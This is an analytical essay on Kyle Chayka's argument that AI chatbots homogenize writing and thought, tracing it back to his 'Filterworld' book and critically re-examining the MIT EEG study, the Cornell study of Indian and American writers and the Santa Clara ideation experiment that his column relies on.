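# Kyle Chayka's argument that AI makes writing and thought more alike

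## What does Chayka argue, and how does it relate to his earlier work?

In his New Yorker column *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (25 June 2025), the journalist Kyle Chayka argued that people who write with chatbots such as ChatGPT drift toward the same words and ideas. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Homogenization means a fall in the variety of texts, ideas or opinions across a group of people. It can happen even if each text is good, as when a thousand competent essays all make the same point.

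Chayka, a staff writer at The New Yorker, has been writing about sameness for about a decade. His weekly column, Infinite Scroll, covers technology and culture. In a 2016 essay for The Verge, he coined the term AirSpace for a minimalist style he saw in coffee shops, hotel lobbies and apartments around the world. He attributed the style largely to Airbnb, according to *Drowning in Mediocre Data* (2024), Brown's review of Chayka's later book "Filterworld: How Algorithms Flattened Culture". The book, published in January 2024, extended the idea from interiors to music, television, travel and news. Chayka's website also lists an earlier book on minimalism, "The Longing for Less", and a forthcoming one on life-changing encounters with culture.

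### The flattening thesis and its critics

"Filterworld" argues at length that recommendation algorithms make culture more uniform, a claim referred to here as the flattening thesis. These algorithms use data on people's behavior to choose which song, video or post a person sees next. In a 2024 radio interview, On the Media's *Micah Speaks To Kyle Chayka About The Filter World*, Chayka listed clicks, likes, reposts and time spent watching as the usual inputs. One old technique compares users. If two people like most of the same bands, and one likes a band the other has never played, the program recommends that band to the other person. This doesn't require judging quality, so the program can record that people listen to Bach more than to Mozart, but not whether Bach is better.

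Creators then adapt to the feeds. Musicians put the catchy hook at the start of a song, where listeners are most likely to hear it. Television writers include one-liners that will work as GIFs, and publishers ask new authors how many followers they have. These examples come from a Fresh Air interview that also appeared on Michigan Public as *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us*. Chayka also said there that feeds offer people things they will tolerate and probably not click away from, so people stop choosing, and work that nobody minds does well.

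In Chayka's account, physical places are the last to change. His usual example is the Generic Coffee Shop, with its white subway tiles, reclaimed-wood tables and Edison bulbs, which he kept finding in city after city from about 2015. He argued that the look spread mainly through Instagram.

Many readers recognized the coffee shop Chayka described, but reviewers were less sure that it proved anything. The harshest review, *Filterworld Is a Confused Critique of Algorithms* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, found almost no evidence in the book beyond anecdote and repeatedly asked, "compared to what?" It also pointed out that Chayka complains about both conformity and extremes, and about both the loss of a shared culture and the rise of a homogeneous one.

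In *Are algorithms making us boring*, Read uses Iceland to illustrate the missing comparison. Tourism there rose sharply after 2010, and Chayka gave Instagram part of the credit. But Iceland also set up a public-private marketing body in 2010, because the financial crisis had wrecked its economy, and Icelandair had sold cheap stopovers since the 1960s. Chayka's book gives readers no way to tell whether fewer people would have gone if Iceland had run the same campaign in a world without Instagram. Read also noticed that some café owners had told Chayka their decor was partly a matter of budget. That explanation doesn't require an algorithm, and the book soon drops it.

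Kevin Munger raised a different objection on the group blog Crooked Timber. He wrote that "The Algorithm" is the answer Mark Zuckerberg would like critics to give. It implies that the platforms control culture and can steer their users' minds, which is more or less what Facebook would like its advertisers to believe.

Chayka has answered some of this criticism. He told On the Media that the old gatekeepers, the record executives and the DJs who took payola, were nothing to be nostalgic about, and that "there's no pure culture" to go back to. When the interviewer asked for a case in which an algorithm had got around the gatekeepers' biases, he named city pop, a Japanese genre of the 1970s and 1980s that found an American audience through YouTube's recommendations long before any record label noticed. In the book, he concedes that Iceland cultivated its own boom. He also worries about both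 conformity and fragmentation, which is less contradictory than it looks, since songs can come to share a form while each listener loses track of what everyone else is hearing.

Munger's point is harder for Chayka to answer. In passages that Brown quotes, Chayka describes recommendation as a set of human decisions presented as technology, which is the right reply, but he then writes that "the algorithm always wins", the sort of sentence Munger was objecting to. He also offers little of the comparison that Reason and Read both asked for. The column has better evidence on this, because it draws on experiments in which some people wrote with AI and others wrote without it.

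### The column's four premises

Those experiments took place at MIT, Cornell and Santa Clara University. Take them away for a moment and the argument of the column comes to this:

1. LLMs are "a technology of averages". Their answers tend toward consensus, in the prose and in the ideas.
2. People can hand over so much of their thinking to an LLM that they become more average too.
3. Influence runs from the machine to the user, and only weakly the other way.
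4. The average is not neutral. It favors a dominant culture, and it suits the companies that sell it.

Chayka gives a sentence or two to his first premise, that LLMs produce typical, often clichéd output because they look for patterns across enormous amounts of data. He treats this as a fact about the technology and offers no measurement of it.

Chayka's argument depends more on the second premise, where he also makes his main concession. He grants that older tools, such as SparkNotes (study guides that students read in place of the book) and the computer keyboard, have also "aided and perhaps enfeebled" writers, but he thinks AI lets people outsource their thinking more thoroughly. He had considered this idea before. In an earlier column, he tried out a model trained on his own articles. Each time he asked this "Robot Kyle" how he felt about being replaced, it concluded that he would end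 up happier. The blog post *If writing is thinking, ordering one’s ideas, generating text with A.I* takes its headline from his suspicion that generating text may be a way to avoid thinking.

Chayka bases the third premise on interviews with researchers. Max Kreminski, who helped analyze the Santa Clara data and now works with the image-generation company Midjourney, told him that users start a session with their own ideas. ChatGPT keeps producing acceptable text quickly, and after a while users slip into a "curationist mode", picking from what it offers. Their ideas do little to change what the model generates, while its output pulls them toward the "center of mass" of all its past users. (The phrase is imprecise, because a chatbot draws mainly on its training text, not on its earlier conversations.) Kreminski also described how a long conversation fills the model's context window, the text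 it can process at one time. Chayka writes that the model then seems more likely to repeat itself.

Aditya Vashistha, one of the Cornell researchers, compared AI suggestions to a teacher who sits behind the writer and keeps offering "the better version" until the writer loses confidence. Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, said that the suggestions work "covertly" and change what people think as well as what they write. Naaman suggested that they might eventually shift what people regard as normal.

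The fourth premise comes mostly from Vauhini Vara, a novelist and journalist whose book "Searches" is partly about AI and selfhood. Vara told Chayka that bland text seems harmless, which hides "a reinforcing of cultural hegemony", meaning that one group's habits pass for everybody's. Blandness also helps OpenAI commercially, because it can turn more people into subscribers if more of them find the output acceptable. As Vara put it, "You have economies of scale if everything is the same."

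Throughout the piece, Chayka argues with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman had recently published a blog post about "the gentle singularity", a smooth passage into a world of very powerful AI, in which the tools "significantly amplify the output of people using them" and many more people can create software and art. Chayka replies that the amplified output may be lower in quality. This shifts the subject slightly, from similarity to quality. Essays can become more alike across a group without any of them getting worse, so evidence that they are more alike isn't evidence that they are worse.

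Chayka acknowledges that the evidence is thin. He writes that the three experiments are one-offs, each with fewer than a hundred subjects by his count, and that much remains to be learned. He closes with an exchange he found in the public feed of Meta's AI app, in which a user asked whether AI might one day surpass human intelligence. The chatbot listed four future scenarios, all good for humanity.

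The ending is neat but doesn't fit the first premise well. People have written a great deal about AI going wrong, so a true average of what people write would surely have included some catastrophes. Chayka partly recognizes this and suggests that Meta may have built in a bias in favor of technology. If so, the answer was narrow more because the company had skewed it than because of averaging. The two explanations call for different remedies, but the column doesn't separate them.

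### From feeds to chatbots

The column's text never mentions Chayka's book "Filterworld" or recommendation algorithms, though readers of the book will probably take the column for a sequel. The only feed it mentions is the one on Meta's app, which it uses for an anecdote. The book's title appears once, in Chayka's biography at the foot of the page.

Chayka does make the connection elsewhere, in a March 2023 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, *Kyle Chayka on his ‘cultural investigations’* (2023). ChatGPT had been released four months earlier, and he was finishing the book. He said feeds had pushed people to conform by promoting only certain kinds of post. Users learned by trial and error what worked (asking everyone what they had for breakfast always did well on Twitter) and then repeated it. AI tools, he said, skip the trial and error and "generate that average solution immediately".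 His phrase for where this leads, "Average Garbage Forever", was already circulating that year. The book does not cover AI. Chayka later told Pini, in *How algorithms flattened culture*, that ChatGPT had not been released when he finished writing, which conflicts with his still finishing the book in March 2023. Brown suggested reading his New Yorker pieces on AI as an addendum to the book.

The two arguments describe the same outcome and the same business logic. A streaming service and a chatbot company both do well by offering something that most people will accept. But the mechanisms differ. A feed selects among works that people have made and changes those works only indirectly, because makers want an audience, while a chatbot supplies the words. A student who writes a practice essay with ChatGPT has no followers to please and no numbers to watch, so the middle step of the flattening thesis,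 in which makers study the feed and adapt to it, does not apply.

Two more differences follow from that. People who tailor their work to a feed generally know they are doing it, and "Filterworld" discusses at length the anxiety this causes, whereas the influence that Naaman describes goes unnoticed. A feed can also turn up something strange, as YouTube did with city pop, because it is already in the catalogue. With a chatbot, either the model or the user has to come up with it. On this reading AI is worse for variety than feeds are, and Chayka seems to agree. In a later newsletter, *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, he looks back at his 2018 essay "Style Is an Algorithm" and at "Filterworld", and says that when he wrote the essay he could not have known that generative AI would automate "not only the consumption but the production of culture".

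The same newsletter includes part of a New Yorker column on Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for the word "taste". In it, Chayka discusses a New York Times poll that asked readers to choose between passages from well-known literature and passages by AI. Nearly half of the participants preferred the AI. One possible conclusion, Chayka writes, is that the internet has warped people's ability to exercise taste. That may be true, but this way of arguing is risky, because if disliking AI prose counts against AI and liking it counts as a symptom of warped taste, no poll could ever count in AI's favor. Chayka made a similar point in an earlier passage, quoted by Willison (2023), about the shoddy machine-made stockings of the Luddites' day. He wrote that many people hoped buyers or the government would refuse the stockings, but "instead, social norms adjusted."

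### Reception

The sharpest response came from the editors of the literary magazine n+1, who dislike AI more than Chayka does. In September 2025 they published n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025), an editorial against what they called the "AI-and-I essay". By their count, The New Yorker alone had run more than a dozen between April and July. In the full text, which also ran as Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, the editors say these essays present alarming figures about students and stories about friends who are hooked, recount the writer's nervous trial of a chatbot, then praise human imperfection and end in resignation. They found it ironic that essays about the sameness of machine prose should read like versions of one essay. They mention Chayka in one sentence, calling it ironic that he declares AI homogenizes thought when his job is to write "more or less the same thing every week".

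It's a good joke, but the column fits the genre badly. Chayka doesn't try out a chatbot, praise human failure or give in at the end. The editors don't dispute his evidence, and they cite the MIT experiment themselves, calling its findings grim. They disagree with him about what writers should do. They think writers should refuse the technology and make other people ashamed of using it. The MIT Media Lab lists Chayka's column on its website.

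Chayka's older idea, AirSpace, has spread more widely than the column. *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors*, an essay on LLMs in The New Atlantis, uses the term to describe what algorithms do to physical places. In *Now Entering*, an essay in Noema, Horwath (2026) calls the homogenization of office work "Airbrain". The word looks like a play on AirSpace, and Horwath, like Chayka, treats the generic look that social media spread through the physical world as an earlier case of the same thing. Horwath, who directs AI operations at a creative technology company, adds that if every firm in an industry puts its problems to the same few LLMs, it is as though they had all hired the same employee, and clients have less reason to pick one firm over another.

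### What exactly is becoming alike?

"A.I. is homogenizing our thoughts" could mean at least three things, and Chayka moves between them without warning.

Chayka's argument could be a claim about what models write. A researcher could test that claim without human users by collecting many model answers to the same question. The anecdote about Meta's chatbot is evidence of this kind, but it includes only one answer.

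Chayka's claim could be about what users write. The evidence for this is the finished text of people who had AI help and were free to edit or ignore it. Most of what the column reports from the three experiments is evidence of this kind. Researchers often compare such texts using a similarity score, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. Software turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares the lists, so two essays in praise of pizza score as similar even if they share few words.

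Chayka's claim could also be about what users think, as the column's title suggests. This is much harder to show, because a student who hands in an average essay with a paragraph pasted from ChatGPT may not have changed any opinions. Testing it would require asking people for their views, or taking the tool away and seeing what they come up with on their own. Naaman's remark that AI suggestions change what people think is a claim of this kind, but the column quotes it from an interview and gives no measurement to support it.

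## What did the MIT experiment show about brains and essays?

Chayka opens his column with the MIT experiment, the only one of the three he discusses that recorded brain signals while people wrote. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston. The researchers randomly assigned 18 to write with ChatGPT as their only source, 18 to use any website except an AI tool, and 18 to write with no tool.

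Each person came in three times during the four-month study. At each session they picked one of three essay questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and had 20 minutes to answer it while wearing a headset with 32 electrodes. They were interviewed afterward. Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, in which nine ChatGPT users wrote without a tool and nine people who had written without one used ChatGPT.

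The team released the paper as a preprint in June 2025, before peer review. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, said that peer review had begun and could take four months to two years. Other researchers still called it a preprint in September 2026, in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use. The most detailed criticism came in January 2026 from Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna*. They praised the dataset but described problems with the design, statistics and reporting. There is no known reply from the MIT team, and no known attempt to repeat the experiment.

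### What the headsets measured

An electroencephalogram (EEG) picks up tiny voltage changes at the scalp. Kosmyna and colleagues used it to study EEG connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely signals at different points on the scalp move together or how well they predict one another. They tested whether the recent signal at one electrode helped to predict the signal at another. Prediction can be stronger in one direction than the other, so they counted each pair of electrodes twice, which makes about 1,000 links. They calculated these links separately for rhythms of different speeds. Chayka mentions two of the rhythms in his column: alpha (8 to 12 cycles a second), which researchers associate with inward attention and creative thinking, and theta (4 to 8 cycles), which they associate with working memory.

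Kosmyna and colleagues compared people who had no tool with people who had ChatGPT. They counted 79 significant alpha links for the group without a tool and 42 for the ChatGPT group. For theta, the counts were 65 and 29. Chayka reported that ChatGPT users showed "less brain activity than either of the other groups", with fewer widespread connections and less alpha and theta connectivity.

The MIT team reported only how the brain signals were related, not how strong they were, and it lists this omission among the study's limitations. "Less brain activity" is therefore the wrong description. Chayka isn't wholly to blame, since the researchers wrote in their abstract that "cognitive activity scaled down" as people had more outside help.

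Stanković and colleagues point out that a link counted as significant only if it was stronger in one group than in another. So 42 is not the number of connections in a ChatGPT user's brain, and a group with fewer significant links doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. The MIT team also writes that no theta link was stronger in the ChatGPT group, which seems to contradict the 29 theta links it credits to that group.

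In the direct comparison between ChatGPT users and search users, total alpha connectivity was almost the same (0.891 and 0.901), and theta connectivity was higher for the ChatGPT users (0.920 against 0.826). Chayka's theta claim therefore holds when ChatGPT users are compared with people who used no tool, but not when they are compared with people who used Google. His overall ranking, with ChatGPT last, still matches the one in the abstract.

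It is unclear how reliable these differences are. Stanković and colleagues calculated that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80% chance would require roughly 100. They also couldn't tell how the MIT team had corrected for running so many tests. With about 1,000 links and the usual 5% threshold, around 50 would look significant by chance alone. The MIT team says it applied a standard correction "when multiple comparisons were involved", but doesn't say which comparisons those were or how strict the correction was.

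Even if the differences are real, it's unclear what they mean. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can mean that a person is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. The paper's interpretations are less even-handed. The team suggested that users' brains had become more efficient when connectivity fell over three sessions with ChatGPT, but called it "under-engagement" when former ChatGPT users showed low connectivity without the tool.

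In their FAQ about the paper, Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "damage". On the project's website, also titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they softened the abstract by replacing "a likely decrease in learning skills" with a call to explore "any potential changes". They also list The New Yorker there among publications that avoided sensationalism, so they apparently didn't mind its phrase "less brain activity".

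### Could people quote their own essays?

After each session, the interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written and to say how much of the essay was theirs. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group failed to quote a sentence correctly and how many claimed full ownership.

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct quotation, session 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
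| No correct quotation, session 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| No correct quotation, session 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

Chayka wrote of the ChatGPT users that "during one round of testing eighty per cent could not quote" from their essays. This is accurate for the first session, in which 15 of the 18 (83%) had trouble quoting anything and the other three got their quotations wrong. But he picked the worst round. In the second session, when everyone knew the question was coming, only two of the 18 reported trouble, so most ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to.

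Stanković and colleagues doubt that being able to recite a sentence is much evidence of learning. ChatGPT's sentences may be harder to memorize, and understanding an argument matters more than repeating its wording. The MIT team also asked people to summarize their main points, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the results.

The ownership figures are less dramatic than the column suggests. Chayka wrote that some ChatGPT users felt "no ownership whatsoever", which was true of three people in the first session, none in the second and one in the third. In the first session, more ChatGPT users than search users claimed the whole essay as their own. The lasting gap was between ChatGPT users and people who wrote unaided, nearly all of whom, unsurprisingly, claimed full ownership in every session.

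### How alike were the essays?

The essays matter more to Chayka's argument than the brain data, but the paper is least clear about them. Kosmyna told him that ChatGPT users' output was "very, very similar for all of these different people". The abstract, however, reports "within-group homogeneity" across all the groups, which would mean that the essays written without tools also resembled one another. These claims can both be true if the essays in every group were somewhat alike and those in the ChatGPT group were the most alike. The researchers argue roughly this in their discussion, where they write that ChatGPT essays on a given topic varied significantly less than the others.

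The researchers compared the essays in several ways, with mixed results. In one comparison, they scored the similarity of every pair of essays within a group. They describe the ChatGPT essays as more similar on a heat map, but give no group averages or significance test in the accompanying text. The comparison also mixed topics. Participants chose their own questions, so if members of a group happened to choose the same ones, their essays would look more alike.

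The names and ideas in the essays provide better evidence. ChatGPT users mentioned the most people, places, dates and works of art, and their pattern of names was the most consistent (Matisse recurred in essays on art). People without tools used 60% fewer names than ChatGPT users. The team also had an LLM map the ideas in each essay, checked the maps by hand and counted how often the same pair of linked ideas appeared in other essays on the topic. Pairs recurred most often in the ChatGPT group and hardly at all among people writing unaided. Several participants prompted ChatGPT in Spanish or Portuguese, but their English essays were still much like the rest of the group's.

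Two English teachers, who graded the essays without knowing that there were groups, also noticed standard ideas and recurring phrases in some essays, which they called "soulless" despite their nearly perfect language. They marked these down for content and uniqueness, but found original examples in some essays that were obviously written by AI. But on the question of whether people have too many choices, the teachers scored ChatGPT users' essays higher for content than those written without aid.

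One result goes against Chayka's argument. The team had Meta's Llama 4 write a standard essay on each question and measured how far the participants' essays were from it. If AI pulls writers toward a machine average, the ChatGPT group's essays should have been closest, but on average they were about as far away as those of people who had used no tool. The search group's were farthest. The test is rough because the standard essays didn't come from ChatGPT, but it is the closest thing in the paper to a direct test of his "technology of averages".

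The column's two examples are based on very few essays. Each group wrote 18 essays per session on a choice of three questions, an average of six per question. Stanković and colleagues say that some of the topic figures come from only two to four essays per group.

The essay question on happiness was "Must our achievements benefit others in order to make us truly happy?" Chayka wrote that ChatGPT users were much more likely to use phrases about career and personal success. The phrases "choose career" and "personal success" did top that group's list, but "choose career" appeared only four times, which could all have come from one essay. The unaided group's top phrases were "true happiness" and "benefit others". The researchers took these as signs of reflective, prosocial thinking, but those writers were largely repeating the question. When the team compared all the phrases used on this question,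 the search group stood out, while the ChatGPT and unaided groups differed little.

The philanthropy claim is harder to check. Chayka wrote that the ChatGPT group "uniformly argued in favor" of the view that fortunate people have more of a moral obligation to help, while the other groups' essays included critiques. The main text of the paper doesn't give a count of essays for and against. It reports that ChatGPT users wrote about "giving" and search users about "homeless" people, which doesn't show which side they took. The claim may have come from Kosmyna, whom Chayka quotes in the next sentence, and it may well be right. But "uniformly" describes only a handful of essays, which could all agree by chance. If 80% of all students would answer yes to this question, six essays picked at random would all be in favor about a quarter of the time, and four would be about 40% of the time.

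### What remained when ChatGPT was gone?

The 20-minute limit encouraged pasting, and the researchers report that most people in the ChatGPT and search groups focused on reusing the tools' output. Only the fourth session shows what ChatGPT users wrote without the tool.

The nine former ChatGPT users showed more connectivity than the unaided group had in its first session, but their connectivity in alpha and in the faster beta rhythm stayed below that group's later peaks. The comparison is between different people, and their tasks also differed, because everyone in the fourth session returned to a topic they had already written about. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting might draw on different mental resources. He also noted that the nine people who switched to ChatGPT showed more connectivity than the original ChatGPT users, the opposite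 of what one might expect.

The quoting results from this session are unusable until the authors correct them. In the results section, the people who had just used ChatGPT gave one correct quotation out of nine, while the former ChatGPT users gave seven. The discussion section reports the reverse, a contradiction that Stanković and colleagues spotted. If the results section is right, people recovered as soon as they wrote for themselves, but if the discussion is right, three sessions with ChatGPT had left them worse at remembering their own work.

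The team also found former ChatGPT users repeating phrases that the ChatGPT group had used earlier, such as "before speaking", and concluded that these users kept to a narrower set of ideas. This is the only evidence in the paper that essays might stay alike after people stop using ChatGPT. It comes from nine people spread over several topics, and the phrase "before speaking" may have come from the essay question, "Should we always think before we speak?" People returning to an old topic may also remember what they wrote last time. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

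They nevertheless used it to introduce the term "cognitive debt" for what builds up when people repeatedly rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. They argue that this debt saves work now but later reduces people's creativity, critical inquiry and resistance to manipulation. The experiment measured none of those long-term effects. Other researchers have since given the term new meanings, neither of which requires people to become more alike. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Storey uses it in software engineering for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. In the economic model of *Cognitive Debt* (2026), it means the stock of AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, check or correct alone.

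The experiment gives some support to the claim that students in a hurry write more similar essays with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that their opinions become more similar. The interviewers asked participants why they had chosen a topic, how they had used the tool and whether they were satisfied, but not whether they agreed with what they had written.

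## What did the Cornell and Santa Clara experiments show, and did the column report them correctly?

The MIT participants all came from universities around Boston. At Cornell, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied what happens when people from different cultures take suggestions from the same model. For their paper, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, they recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They presented the work in April 2025 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction.

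Each participant wrote four short texts in English, of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers based this mix on a model of culture as an onion, with visible things such as food on the outside and values at the core. They hoped the email would reveal values that people hold without noticing.

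The researchers randomly assigned an autocomplete tool to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, and the rest wrote unaided. When a writer with the tool paused for a tenth of a second, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab or ignore by typing on. The researchers gave the model the topic but not the writer's nationality. In trials, it suggested Western things by default and Indian ones once the text had an Indian context.

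Writers accepted only 1,476 of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, but those supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans'.

### How much closer did the essays get?

Agarwal and colleagues scored how similar each Indian participant's essay was to each American participant's essay on the same topic. The average score was 0.48 when neither writer had AI and 0.54 when both did. They measured the size of this rise with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.44, which researchers usually call small to medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-assisted essays would be more alike than a random unaided pair about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

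The researchers report a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. But their test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, when all of them came from 118 people. Each unaided Indian essay appears in 29 pairs, so one unusual essay lowers 29 scores. The averages are still right, but they are less certain than the p-value implies.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict a writer's nationality from the essay's embedding. It was correct for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of AI-assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been correct for 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so the program could barely distinguish the two nationalities.

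The email result is the most interesting one in the paper, although it comes from only 118 emails. A loss of obvious Indian references is unlikely to explain it, because people rarely name a favorite dish or film star in a leave request. But the model's most common suggestions for the task included stock office phrases such as "finds you well" and "request a two-week". Two groups that both accept these phrases will sound alike, even if neither becomes noticeably more American.

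### Did Indians write more like Americans?

A similarity score between Indian and American essays can't show which group's writing changed, because the score is the same in both directions. The researchers therefore compared AI-assisted essays from each group with unaided essays from the other. AI-assisted Indian essays were closer to unaided American essays than unaided Indian essays were (d = 0.22). AI also made American essays more similar to unaided Indian ones, but by less (d = 0.12). The researchers inferred that AI was making Indians write more like Americans to a greater extent than it was making Americans write like Indians.

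The inference is reasonable, but both effects are small. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the model, which may be why their writing shifted further. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance on AI is itself a cultural difference and that correcting for it would hide the harm. Their reply is fair as a prediction of what happens when people use these tools freely, but it doesn't tell us whether the same amount of AI text would have shifted both groups' writing equally.

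The rise in similarity was largest when both groups had AI, and Americans' writing became more alike by about as much as Indians' writing did. Both groups probably moved toward GPT-4o's writing style, which is closer to the American one.

The model's corrections to the Indians' English may have contributed to the convergence, but they can't be the whole cause. The researchers ran every essay through a grammar checker with more than 6,000 rules, turning off its spelling rules because they flagged Indian names. If corrections explained the convergence, errors should have fallen most in the Indian essays. But errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the drop was statistically significant only for the Americans.

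AI made the Indians' vocabulary more varied. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of different words in each essay by the total number of words. Without AI, the Indians repeated words more than the Americans did. With AI, that difference disappeared, while the Americans' vocabulary hardly changed. A set of essays can therefore become more alike even as the wording of each one becomes more varied.

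*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 14,262 papers from the conference where the Cornell team presented. Vocabulary has grown more varied in recent years. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but the amount they share was back at its historical level by 2026. Measuring only vocabulary or only shared phrasing could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

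### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Chayka reports the main Cornell result correctly but is less reliable on the details. Indian and American writing became more similar when the writers used AI, and the researchers described this as a shift toward Western styles.

Chayka writes that each experiment had fewer than a hundred subjects, but the Cornell experiment had 118, so the column makes his evidence sound weaker than it is.

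Chayka's other mistake is more serious. He wrote that AI users were most likely to name pizza as their favorite food, with sushi second, and Christmas as their favorite holiday. In the paper, these are the model's first suggestions, which people were free to ignore. Among the Indian participants, three of 24 (13%) chose Christmas without AI and five of 36 (14%) chose it with AI. Sushi appeared in no essays without AI and in three with it. The published figures do not support his claim about pizza and Christmas.

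Most readers probably remember that sentence best, and it suggests that AI had changed what people like. Even the three sushi essays don't show that, because someone paid to write 50 words about food may accept the suggestion "sushi" for convenience and still prefer biryani.

In the paper's main text, the researchers report that 16 of the 36 Indians with AI named an Indian public figure, but the full list in the appendix adds up to 23. That list has 16 different Indian names (five people chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan), so the researchers may have counted names instead of people. If the appendix is right, the share who chose an Indian was slightly higher with AI (23 of 36, or 64%) than without it (13 of 24, or 54%).

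Chayka also wrote that an "A.I.-generated essay" on chicken biryani was likely to leave out ingredients such as nutmeg and lemon pickle and to mention "rich flavors and spices" instead. The detail comes from a single pair of essays printed as an illustration, so it can't show what such essays were likely to say. "A.I.-generated" is also too strong, because people typed about half the characters themselves.

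The other examples in the appendix are mixed. An unaided writer on dosa lists what goes into the chutneys, while one with AI calls the dish "culturally significant" and popular "in India and beyond", as a tourist leaflet might. But in the essays on the harvest festival Pongal, the unaided writer mentions "drawing colours on the grounds", while the one with AI uses the proper word for the patterns, kolams. The essays in each pair are by different people, so AI may not explain all of the contrast.

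### ChatGPT against a deck of cards

The Santa Clara experiment studied ideas rather than essays. For *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski recruited 36 people and excluded three from the analysis because they hadn't followed instructions. About a third were students and nearly a third worked in creative jobs. Most already used chatbots at least once a week.

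Every participant used both ChatGPT and the cards, in random order, so each person served as their own comparison. Chayka instead described two groups, one using ChatGPT and the other using the cards. He also dated the data to 2024. The paper came out in June of that year, but the sessions probably took place in 2023, because participants used versions of ChatGPT 3.5 from May and August 2023.

The cards were Oblique Strategies, a deck by the musician Brian Eno and the painter Peter Schmidt that gives artists cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down" and "Destroy the most important thing". With each tool, people had eight minutes to think of ways to improve a toy or a jigsaw puzzle, then eight more to imagine the consequences of something impossible, such as very weak gravity or a fog that hides everything but people's feet. The researchers asked for as many ideas as possible, and for ideas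 nobody else would have.

They turned each idea into an embedding and measured how far it lay from an average. A smaller distance means more similar ideas. The table shows the main results.

| Average result | ChatGPT | Oblique Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the whole group's ideas | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Distance from the person's own other ideas | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Number of ideas | 8.4 | 7.3 |
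| Number of categories the ideas covered | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Ideas that nobody else had | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Responsibility people felt for their ideas | 48% | 64% |
| Rating of the tool as a creative aid | 78% | 74% |

With ChatGPT, the group's ideas were more alike (p = 0.038), but the spread of each person's ideas was practically unchanged. (The 0.24 and the 0.65 are probably not on the same scale, since people's ideas would normally be closer to their own average than to everyone's, so only the comparison across each row is useful.) People using ChatGPT also had more ideas, in more categories, but felt less responsible for them. One said that ChatGPT "allowed me to turn my brain off".

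The convergence result barely passes the usual 5% significance threshold, and it depends on how originality is measured. The difference in ideas that nobody else had could easily be chance, and two other ways of counting rare ideas showed no clear difference between the tools. This would be weak evidence on its own, but de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, later pooled 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect across users, which was stronger when the task constrained people's ideas.

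Nobody in the Santa Clara experiment worked without a tool. The cards are meant to push people out of their usual ways of thinking, so part of the gap may have come from the cards making ideas more varied. Anderson and colleagues conclude only that ChatGPT homogenizes ideas more than "at least some plausible alternative" tools do. They had wondered beforehand whether the cards might homogenize ideas more than ChatGPT, because the deck is small and everyone draws from the same one. That didn't happen, and their explanation is that a card is useless until someone interprets it, and people interpret it differently, whereas ChatGPT's answer already looks finished.

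The researchers also saw that about two-thirds of participants wrote down several ideas of their own before consulting ChatGPT, as Kreminski told Chayka users tend to do. Only one person pasted in ChatGPT's entire output. But those who began with their own ideas ended up no more original than those who went straight to the chatbot. Of the 36 participants, 31 copied the task into ChatGPT, which tends to give similar answers to the same question.

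### How can each person's list stay varied while the group's ideas shrink?

Suppose ten people each list seven ways to improve a stuffed toy, and their lists overlap so little that a toy company reading them all finds 50 different ideas. Now suppose each person lists eight ideas with ChatGPT's help, but most of the ideas are the same from list to list. Each list is longer and just as varied as before, but the company, which needed the lists to differ from one another, finds only 15 different ideas.

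This is hard for individual users to notice. Anderson and colleagues point out that people can keep adding to their own list until it looks varied enough, but they can't see anyone else's. The Cornell writers also benefited individually, since both nationalities finished their texts about a third faster with AI.

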